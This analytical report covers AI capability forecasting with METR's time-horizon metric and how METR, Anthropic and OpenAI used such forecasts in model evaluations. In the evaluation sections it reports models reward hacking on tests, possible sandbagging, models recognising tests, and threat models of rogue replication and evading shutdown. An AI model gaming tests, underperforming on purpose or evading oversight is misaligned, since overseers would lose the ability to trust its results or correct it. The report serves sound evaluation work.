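These benchmarks share flaws, so they are not independent confirmation. But they still gave very different horizons for computer use, which means they can reveal differences between abilities. A developer worried about biological weapons, for instance, shouldn't use a software horizon to set the date, because making a weapon requires physical laboratory work that no software task tests.

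### Success half the time

Many readers take a 50% horizon of eight hours to mean that they can hand over eight-hour jobs. Whether this saves time depends on how long it takes to brief the model and check its work. If that takes $s$ hours, and a person has to redo the whole job of $t$ hours whenever the model fails, the expected human time is

$$s + (1-p)\,t,$$

where $p$ is the model's success rate. For an eight-hour job with a 50% success rate and one hour of briefing and checking, this comes to five hours, a saving of three. If briefing and checking take four hours, it comes to eight, and the model saves nothing. The formula also assumes that the checker catches every failure. Kwa writes that some critical or hard-to-check tasks need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating.

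Doubling a model's time horizon does not double the amount of work people can automate. A stronger model may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Kwa says that converting horizons into a research speed-up would require recording how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and fixing.

A horizon at 99% reliability would be more useful to a company that wants to delegate safety-critical work, but METR can't measure one. Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, no model could pass more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

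For misuse, a 50% success threshold can be too strict. If an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each of 20 unrelated companies, the chance of at least one success is 88%. A lab that dismisses a cyberattack result because the model "usually fails" is expecting the reliability it would want from an employee, but an attacker may need only one success.

Very long horizons are also ambiguous, because METR's tasks are self-contained and most months-long human projects involve other people. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. METR had no tasks that could test this. Forecasts that extend the trend this far also depend heavily on whether each doubling comes faster than the last. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Model, the predicted arrival of fully automated programming ranges from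 2028 to 2050 across plausible values of that parameter.

### Training towards the test

About a third of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions, which may have ended up in training data. A model that has seen a solution can pass a task it couldn't otherwise solve. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks that METR used in its original study. Eleven of those had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public but the solutions were not.

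Removing the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, which is less than one doubling, or under three months of progress at the latest pace. This suggests the problem is limited. But a developer can also raise a model's score by training it on tasks similar to METR's. Any task that software can grade can become a training exercise, because the software can reward the model's successful attempts. Kwa writes that to avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would essentially have to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, "which is hard".

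How much it matters that a developer trained for a test depends on the decision. A model that has practised thousands of break-ins is better at breaking in, so a high score on hacking tasks is a good reason for stronger safeguards even if the developer trained the model for those tasks. The same score is weak evidence that the model can run a research project, because developers can't produce practice research projects nearly as easily as practice break-ins.

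### Benchmarks against real work

METR has the clearest case of field evidence conflicting with a benchmark. In early 2025, it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

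Models at that time had horizons of about an hour on METR's scale. If maintainers are 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, that hour is only 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work, while the tasks in the trial took about two hours on average. The two results would then be compatible, and the mistake would be using the horizon, which naturally suggested a speed-up, to predict how much AI would help people who already knew the project.

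METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and published an update on February 24, 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considered these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. The trial therefore probably missed much of the work on which AI helps most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

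METR thinks developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data can't show how much more. METR has also been trying methods that don't require anyone to give up AI, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

By late 2026, AI companies were publishing their own field data. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) broke the results down by type of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs and completed, without help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but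 failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

One horizon can't represent all three results. The 46% figure suggests a 50% horizon of slightly under two to four hours on tasks that OpenAI's staff assign, while GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's new tests was about a working week. If the staff were using models of similar strength, the horizon on their tasks was at least ten times shorter.

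In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted the models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than the one in Google's. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months.

Part of this gap probably comes from the conversion. Moss, who reanalyzed METR's data, thought METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. If he is right, fixing that error alone would shrink the gap with OpenAI's data from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam also discusses critics' objections that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert, that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the other two companies', and that some of the assigned tasks may be impossible. METR's test designers try to remove impossible tasks, but an employee can easily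 ask for something that can't be done.

Naam's more serious finding is that the gap has been growing. According to Faisal, it has roughly tripled since June. A growing gap means that the benchmark trend is too steep to use as a forecast of real work, whereas a constant gap would only push the forecast dates back. The evidence so far covers a few months and mostly one company. Staff may also have been assigning harder tasks as the agents improved. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex work, which would hold down their success rate even as they improved.

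### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Estimating a model's horizon requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. METR's original collection contained only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which most of the progress in 2025 occurred.

Suppose that a test's longest tasks are six problems of 16 hours each. With the slope of the fitted curve from the earlier invented example ($\beta = 0.84$), and counting only these six results, the estimated horizon is:

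| 16-hour tasks passed | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 16 hours |
| 4 of 6 | 36 hours |
| 5 of 6 | 109 hours |
| 6 of 6 | No upper limit |

Two more passes raise the model's result from 16 hours to 109 hours, equivalent to ten months of progress at the latest doubling time. The last three rows also describe tasks longer than any in the test, so their values depend entirely on the shape of the curve.

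METR's real estimates show the same weakness. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the tests were nearly saturated and that it was "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" in that range. The interval extended much further above the estimate than below it because the test had many tasks that could show the model's horizon was shorter than 12 hours and few that could show it was longer.

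Saturation can make real progress look like a plateau if several models pass every working task and differ only by luck on the faulty ones. It can also create an apparent jump when one model passes two or three more tasks. A developer that sees either pattern should check how many tasks produced the result before adjusting its safeguards.

Adding longer tasks makes a test less saturated but more dependent on estimates of how long people take, because timing people on long tasks is expensive. At METR's earlier pay rates, three successful attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $6,000 to $12,000, and three at a 167-hour task would cost $25,000 to $50,000, not counting bonuses or failed attempts. METR therefore estimates many of the times. Even in its January 2026 collection, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a valid measurement.

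### METR's November 2026 update

The title of METR's November 20 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, says research-related abilities are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". The update keeps the time horizon but adds diagnostic checks on it, a second statistical model and tasks that software can't score. According to Faisal, the human completion times in the new task collection are mostly estimates.

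Some of the added tasks require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs on whether they could use them in their own work. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models did improve at designing evaluations. A year earlier they were all "clearly below the bar", whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". But these categories are too coarse to calculate a doubling time, and there are only a few such tasks. METR's Matt Putz called this kind of work "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends in it to remain difficult to establish.

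Reinforcement learning could explain why judgement lags behind. It works best when software can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded, as in programming and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

The most important unknown in automated AI research is how much judgement the work needs. If researchers can replace judgement with many cheap experiments, the trend on checkable tasks is a reasonable guide. If they can't, models may do most of the programming for years while human judgement still limits the pace of research.

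### Combining measures

Several indicators are better than one only if they can go wrong for different reasons.

| Indicator | Uses human task times | Automatic scoring and familiar types of task | Its own main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Yes, mostly estimated for long tasks | Mostly | Few tasks at the top of the scale |
| WeirdML horizon | Yes, guessed by AI models | Yes | A narrow set of machine learning problems |
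| ECI | No | Mostly | Points with no natural unit |
| METR's judgement tasks | Not needed for the staff's scores | No | Too few tasks for a trend |
| Success on employees' tasks | Yes, to sort tasks by length | Less than in benchmarks | The company controls the data, and the mix of tasks changes |
| Randomised trial | No, it times the work itself | No | Slow, and people refuse to work without AI |

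A second measure can add little if it is similar to the first. *WeirdML time horizons* used AI models' estimates of how long people would take to solve its problems, because its author had no money to pay people to solve them. Its horizons doubled every 4.8 months, close to METR's rate for the same period, but its 38-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 was about three times METR's figure. Both measures depend on estimates for long tasks, so the similar rates don't rule out a bias in how people and AI models make those estimates.

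The ECI avoids this problem as long as it stays in its own units. If its slope and the slope of METR's trend both steepen at about the same time, errors in human times are an unlikely explanation. Converting ECI scores into hours relies on METR's horizons, so it reintroduces their errors. This weakness affects both the four-month doubling time mentioned earlier and Naam's comparison. Even in its own units, the index can't show whether progress on benchmarks carries over to work that software can't score.

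Judgement tasks, field data and trials can test for what a single benchmark misses, although each gives a less precise estimate of the rate of progress. A sensible set of indicators would include a time horizon, an index that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans, and at least one measurement of real work. Adding a small trial would be more informative than adding a fourth automatically scored benchmark.

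When the indicators disagree, a developer should give most weight to the one that most closely resembles the danger. Software can check whether a break-in worked, and an attacker can try again, so a steep benchmark trend in hacking is a good reason to act even if employees find the same models disappointing for other work. The judgement tasks are more relevant to the threshold of replacing all research staff. Choosing which indicator to weight most is harder for the threshold of doubled progress, because AI could speed up research substantially while people still make the important decisions.

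Averaging the dates is usually a mistake. Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build, and the company will next review its plans in three months. The benchmark trend puts the crossing 10 months away, and the field data put it 28 months away. The average is 19 months, a date neither measure supports, and a company relying on it would wait for the review. If the benchmark is right, the safeguard would then be two months late. Under the earlier assumption that being late is ten times as bad as starting unnecessarily, the company should start now if it thinks there is more than a 9% chance that the benchmark is the better guide.

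A developer can also investigate the disagreement. It could take tasks its staff have assigned, rewrite them with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, and run the same model on both versions. If the model does much better on the rewritten tasks, messiness explains much of the gap. The developer could also time both maintainers and outsiders on those tasks to see how much of the gap depends on whose times are used. The reader who debated Witkin in Transformer's comments wanted critics to write down predictions about how far the trend would carry over to other work. If a developer writes down its own predictions before running the tests, it can't choose the most convenient indicator afterwards.

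## Using an extrapolation to judge one model

A company about to release a model can use a forecast in two opposite ways. It can argue that the model is safe because even fast progress would keep its next few successors below a dangerous level, as METR argued in its 2025 evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Or it can add safeguards before tests clearly show they are needed, because progress may soon make them necessary, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did that year.

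### Leaving room for the next model

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead its testers, or sabotage AI development. It was also unlikely to be capable of "rogue replication", which means acquiring the resources it needs to run independently of humans and evading attempts to shut it down. METR thought these conclusions held "with some margin" and would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3, OpenAI's previous leading model, to GPT-5.

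METR needed that margin because these dangers can begin before release, while the developer is using a new model internally and thieves could steal its weights. METR pointed out that if it had found a serious risk in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before it received access. Its judgement was therefore most useful for what it implied about the models OpenAI would train next.

The allowance was small, since GPT-5's measured 50% horizon was 1.5 times o3's, a difference of 0.6 doublings. METR estimated o3's horizon at about 1 hour 30 minutes and GPT-5's at about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval for GPT-5 of 65 minutes to four and a half hours. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's estimate rose by about as much as the entire allowance.

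METR also noticed that its definition was circular, because it treated further development as safe as long as that development did not improve the model much. In its next report, METR specified a six-month period instead.

### Projecting six months past GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised in programming. METR again considered rogue replication and a tenfold speed-up of AI researchers, both of which it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. It did not assess the model's alignment or the risk of misuse, including for biological weapons.

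The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. That fell between the predictions of METR's seven-month and four-month trends, so METR saw no sign of a sudden jump. It then estimated how far OpenAI could get in six months if the trend held:

1. It resampled its data many times. Each time it estimated both the model's current horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models over the past few years.
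2. It started the growth 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons.

The extrapolation gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Most other reasonable extrapolations also stayed under 20 hours, so METR used 20 hours as its conservative upper limit.

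A simpler calculation shows how much this depends on the two inputs. Counting from 60 days before the release to late April gives about seven months of growth:

| Doubling time | Horizon in April 2026, starting from 2 h 42 min | Starting from the upper limit of 5 h 50 min |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 hours | 12 hours |
| 4 months | 9 hours | 20 hours |
| 3 months | 14 hours | 29 hours |
| 2 months | 31 hours | 66 hours |

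METR's worst case is well below most of the right-hand column. Judging by the projection's interval, its typical growth rate was probably about one doubling every six months. That is close to the long-run trend, so the projection was less aggressive than it looks. At the 89-day doubling time that METR later estimated for models since 2024, about 14 hours is the central forecast, not the worst case. The projection also covered only OpenAI. By February, a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's newer tasks.

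### From a horizon to a danger

METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger. For research, its argument was about the human time that remains when AI writes the code. Suppose that briefing the AI and checking its work take a share $s$ of the time the work would take by hand, and that people have to redo a share $f$ of it. Even if the AI works instantly, the speed-up is at most

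$$\frac{1}{s+f}.$$

If checking takes 10% of the time and nothing needs redoing, the speedup is at most tenfold. METR thought that checking, correcting and understanding AI-written code would take more than 10% of the time in at least some areas, and expected models to fail more than 20% of the time on day-long tasks. If checking takes 10% of the time ($s = 10\%$) and the failure rate is 20% ($f = 20\%$), the speedup is at most 3.3-fold.

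Rogue replication would require a model to work reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. METR doubted that models would manage this, because they usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Earlier agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

These are good arguments that a model doesn't pose the two dangers METR chose, but they can't show that it falls below other thresholds. For example, a model that made researchers three times as productive would be far below METR's tenfold threshold, but it might still help a company towards Anthropic's threshold of doubled overall progress.

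### How large the margin was

METR stated that a horizon of 20 hours was below the level at which it would consider a model dangerous, but it did not give that level. The measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes is 2.9 doublings below 20 hours, with an unknown further margin before the dangerous level. A reader therefore can't tell whether an error of one doubling would have changed the conclusion. If METR had specified a dangerous level, such as 40 hours, anyone could have redone the calculation with a faster trend.

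Some of the evidence for the margin did not depend on the trend. METR tested the model on two programming projects that it estimated would take a skilled person more than 20 hours: a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game. The final model and an earlier version made five attempts at each project between them, and all failed, as GPT-5's had. One attempt at the stargazing program got noticeably further than GPT-5 had. Ten failures on two tasks aren't enough to measure the model's time horizon, but they make it unlikely that the horizon was already close to 20 hours.

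METR's ability to detect trouble later was weaker. To find out how long a horizon its tasks could measure, METR combined the best result any model had achieved on each task. This hypothetical model had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed seven possibly faulty tasks. A real model at the projected 13 hours would have been near the limit of the test, so METR might have needed new tasks to tell whether its worst case had occurred.

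The argument also assumed that the trend would hold. METR could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power, and it had been making projections for only about eight months. METR used confidential information from OpenAI to justify the 20-hour limit. That probably improved the forecast, since a developer knows its own plans, but it also means outsiders can't check the most important assumption.

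### Cheating and deliberate failure

A low score is reassuring only if the model could not have done better. METR tried the model with OpenAI's own agent software, but it did worse than with METR's, with an estimated horizon below one hour. METR also allowed 32 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt, its highest limit up to then, and found little benefit beyond 5 million.

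METR also looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and METR's staff confirmed 14, which they counted as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Doing that and removing the seven faulty tasks gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR still considered that far from concerning, but the upper end of the interval is close to its projected limit for six months later.

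Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to exclude. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning, and a monitor flagged seven, all of them false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. But none of the 81 transcripts came from HCAST, the collection that supplied 90 of the 170 tasks behind the horizon estimate. A model might also sandbag without mentioning it in its written reasoning. METR knew that the model could probably recognise METR's tests, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 sometimes changed its approach according to the kind of test it thought it was in.

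METR therefore relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR did not verify these assurances. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) presents this kind of assurance checklist as one of the main advances of the GPT-5 evaluation. METR also noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, although both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material.

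The schedule left little time to investigate. OpenAI confirmed the final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 11, then warned the next day that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR shared a preliminary report on November 14.

METR had good grounds for its conclusion about this model. The score, the failed projects and the other benchmarks OpenAI shared all pointed to a mild improvement over GPT-5, and the model would have had to hide its ability on all of them to mislead METR. The six-month forecast had weaker support because it depended on an unstated danger level and a trend that was already speeding up.

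### When the trend replaces the measurement

By mid-2026, METR could no longer make the argument in the same way. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the model "roughly on-trend", partly because of a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic.

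Two and a half weeks later, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard software. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The same choice had changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by a factor of 1.4, but it changed GPT-5.6 Sol's by a factor of about 24 or more. That is at least 4.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

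METR considered none of these numbers robust. It used other benchmark scores and "the long-term trend in AI capabilities" to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

In 2025, METR measured a model, found that it was on the trend, and extended the trend, but in June 2026 the trend was itself part of the evidence about where a model stood. A past trend is reasonable evidence when a measurement fails, since most models have followed it. However, if testers read every ambiguous result as on-trend, they will miss a break in the trend, which is what they most need to find. The June 2026 conclusion therefore depended on the other benchmarks, which came from the developer.

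METR has since relied more on developers' information. According to METR (2026), its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, with METR's own tests as a supplement. METR had already planned to move away from judging single models. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) proposes regular assessments of each company as a whole, which are better suited to dangers that begin with internal use than a test just before release.

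### Acting early on a forecast

Using a forecast to justify caution takes much less evidence than using it to reassure. A tester who wants to reassure people has to show that a dangerous model is very unlikely, while a developer can justify early safeguards by showing that one is likely enough for their benefits to outweigh their drawbacks.

Anthropic did this in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft of model weights. Its policy required ASL-3 for models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below that threshold not to need ASL-3. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to be near or over the threshold soon.

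Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to apply these protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to need practice running them. Anthropic therefore started the work because of the forecast, before it had test results for the finished model.

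Those results supported the decision. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

Anthropic accurately called the step precautionary, but the word makes it sound more voluntary than it was. The policy put the burden of proof on the company, and Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Anthropic did freely choose to start work on the safeguards early. Otherwise, it might have had to delay the release while it built classifiers to block dangerous answers and put in place more than 100 security controls.

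The classifiers added as a precaution used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025). The company expected "upcoming AI models" to reach its High level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. It had already built early versions of its safeguards into models below that level, such as o3, and had used them to find problems in its review process.

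ChatGPT agent, released the following month, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI took this step as a precaution in both cases, and stated that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could give a novice that kind of help. These decisions therefore show that OpenAI had safeguards ready to switch on when its tests became ambiguous, but they don't show that the forecast was correct.

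OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) placed that model below High in cybersecurity but predicted that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High. This committed OpenAI to prepare for that possibility but not to apply High cybersecurity safeguards to every new model, although it was already applying High biology safeguards to its leading models.

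OpenAI supported the forecast with scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and find hidden text. The scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Two points are very little evidence for a trend. On the S-shaped scale that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, another equal improvement would bring the score to 96%, where the test could hardly distinguish between models. OpenAI had also said in November that excelling on all three of its cyber tests was necessary but not sufficient for High. The scores were a good reason to prepare, but they weren't enough to predict when a model would cross the threshold.

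The wording of the threshold also changed. In the November card, a model could reach High by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. In the December post, it could do so by developing previously unknown remote exploits against "well-defended" systems. The two definitions may describe similar models, but a forecast that a model will cross a threshold is hard to check if the definition changes.

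### What to look for in a system card

A reader can judge a forecast about a particular model from four details: a threshold the developer set before seeing the results, the margin below that threshold, the period the forecast covers, and the event that would end it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, shows how current practice compares with METR's report from November 2025. The right-hand column combines the card's executive summary with the policy in force at the time.

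| What to look for | METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Anthropic on Opus 5.5, for automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set beforehand | Tenfold speed-up of researchers, or rogue replication, with no horizon attached | Replacing all research staff, or doubled progress because of AI |
| Margin | Up to 20 hours is safe, but the dangerous level is unstated | "Far from" replacing staff, with no figure |
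| Period covered | Six months | No forecast period in the summary |
| What ends the conclusion | A break in the trend | A significantly more capable model, or the next regular Risk Report |

Anthropic's threshold is more explicit, but the finding in the card addresses only part of it. Anthropic wrote that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". The policy covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects, and it does not require the acceleration to be sustained. A reader who compared the two texts would have noticed that the summary did not say whether Anthropic expected such an acceleration. Seven weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expected.

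Comparisons with an earlier model also need care. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. That reasoning is sensible for one release, but four successive models that each improve by a factor of 1.5 add up to about a fivefold improvement. A developer therefore has to keep comparing new models with the capability threshold.

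The same card contains a small example of a margin in cybersecurity. Anthropic temporarily set its safeguards to block more than it thought necessary while it worked on reducing the number of legitimate requests they blocked.

What the outside testers tried to establish also matters. Anthropic described external testing as consistent with its finding on automated research. METR (2026), whose evaluation appears in the card, had five tasks and ten business days of access. It stated that it did not aim to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its results can support the company's judgement but not confirm it.

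The date of an assessment and the model version tested also matter. METR published its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 when the model was released on November 9, but it had made the observations by September 23, on an early version (METR, 2026). METR found a "substantial step" beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks that software can check. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain about this. Before the summary appeared, METR had published a broader assessment based on much more of Anthropic's internal information, and it directed readers to that assessment.

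## Judging whether AI has doubled the rate of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's finding of November 10, 2026 ended an argument that began in February, when the company first described how much of its own research its models could do. Over those months, Anthropic and METR moved from asking whether a model could replace researchers to asking how much faster the researchers were working.

### The February report and its staff survey

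In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument relied partly on a survey of employees about their use of Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the argument in May. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen no other evidence.

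Most of the problems were in the survey. METR thought Anthropic had asked too few people, offered answers that were too coarse and framed the questions badly. METR's research had also shown that people are poor at this kind of estimate. In its 2025 trial, developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey.

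METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and there were no public reports of the model automating any of those fields. This is good evidence against full automation, but it is little help in judging whether there was a partial speed-up, which could happen inside a company without anyone outside noticing.

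METR objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced anyone. It recommended a larger survey with finer-grained answers, and other indicators that would give earlier warning. Anthropic already had some such indicators. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration among the unpublished evidence behind the report.

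### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier leading models on the AECI, the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. This jump produced Anthropic's slope ratios of 1.86 to 4.3.

The gains with Mythos looked like a dramatic acceleration in their size and speed, which are two of the three conditions that matter here. The third is whether AI caused the gains, and Anthropic attributed them to human research instead. If that is right, they were not the start of runaway self-improvement. Mythos was also a new and larger class of model than Opus, and one increase in model size can produce a one-time jump in capability.

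The next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.7, supported that explanation, scoring only 1.0 point above the old trend, or about one month ahead of it. Its score did not affect the slope ratio because it was weaker than Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also surveyed its staff again, and they reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned the figure. It asked what the survey questions were and how long people had spent answering them, and suggested that Anthropic admit it if the survey was low-effort. It guessed that AI sped up researchers' work by a factor of about 1.55.

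### The public and private versions of the August report

By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the public version of its second Risk Report of the year, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

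The unpublished version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the unpublished figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

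I think METR has the better of this.

A factor of 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. Anthropic's wording was defensible as a best guess, particularly since it suspected its estimate was too high. But its threshold is a factor of two, so readers needed to know that the company considered it plausible that it had already passed that point.

The report also covered "Model 2", an unreleased model that Anthropic kept for internal use. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic called it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but not by as much as Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6. It beat Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points on the AECI, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic did not train it in a wide range of general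 skills because it had a narrower purpose. If so, a general index can understate progress in the models that matter most for automated research.

In November, after reading the private report for a larger investigation, METR judged that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies.

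METR got some of that evidence between August 12 and October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also provided forecasts of a future model's results. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for analysing the data. The team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

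Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

| METR's estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI trend since October 2025, compared with the earlier trend | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
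| Range across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 |

The confidence interval alone leaves it uncertain whether the true ratio is above 2. Treating the interval's upper half as half of a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale gives a probability of about 40% that it is. The choice of analysis adds to the uncertainty, since some reasonable choices show almost no speed-up.

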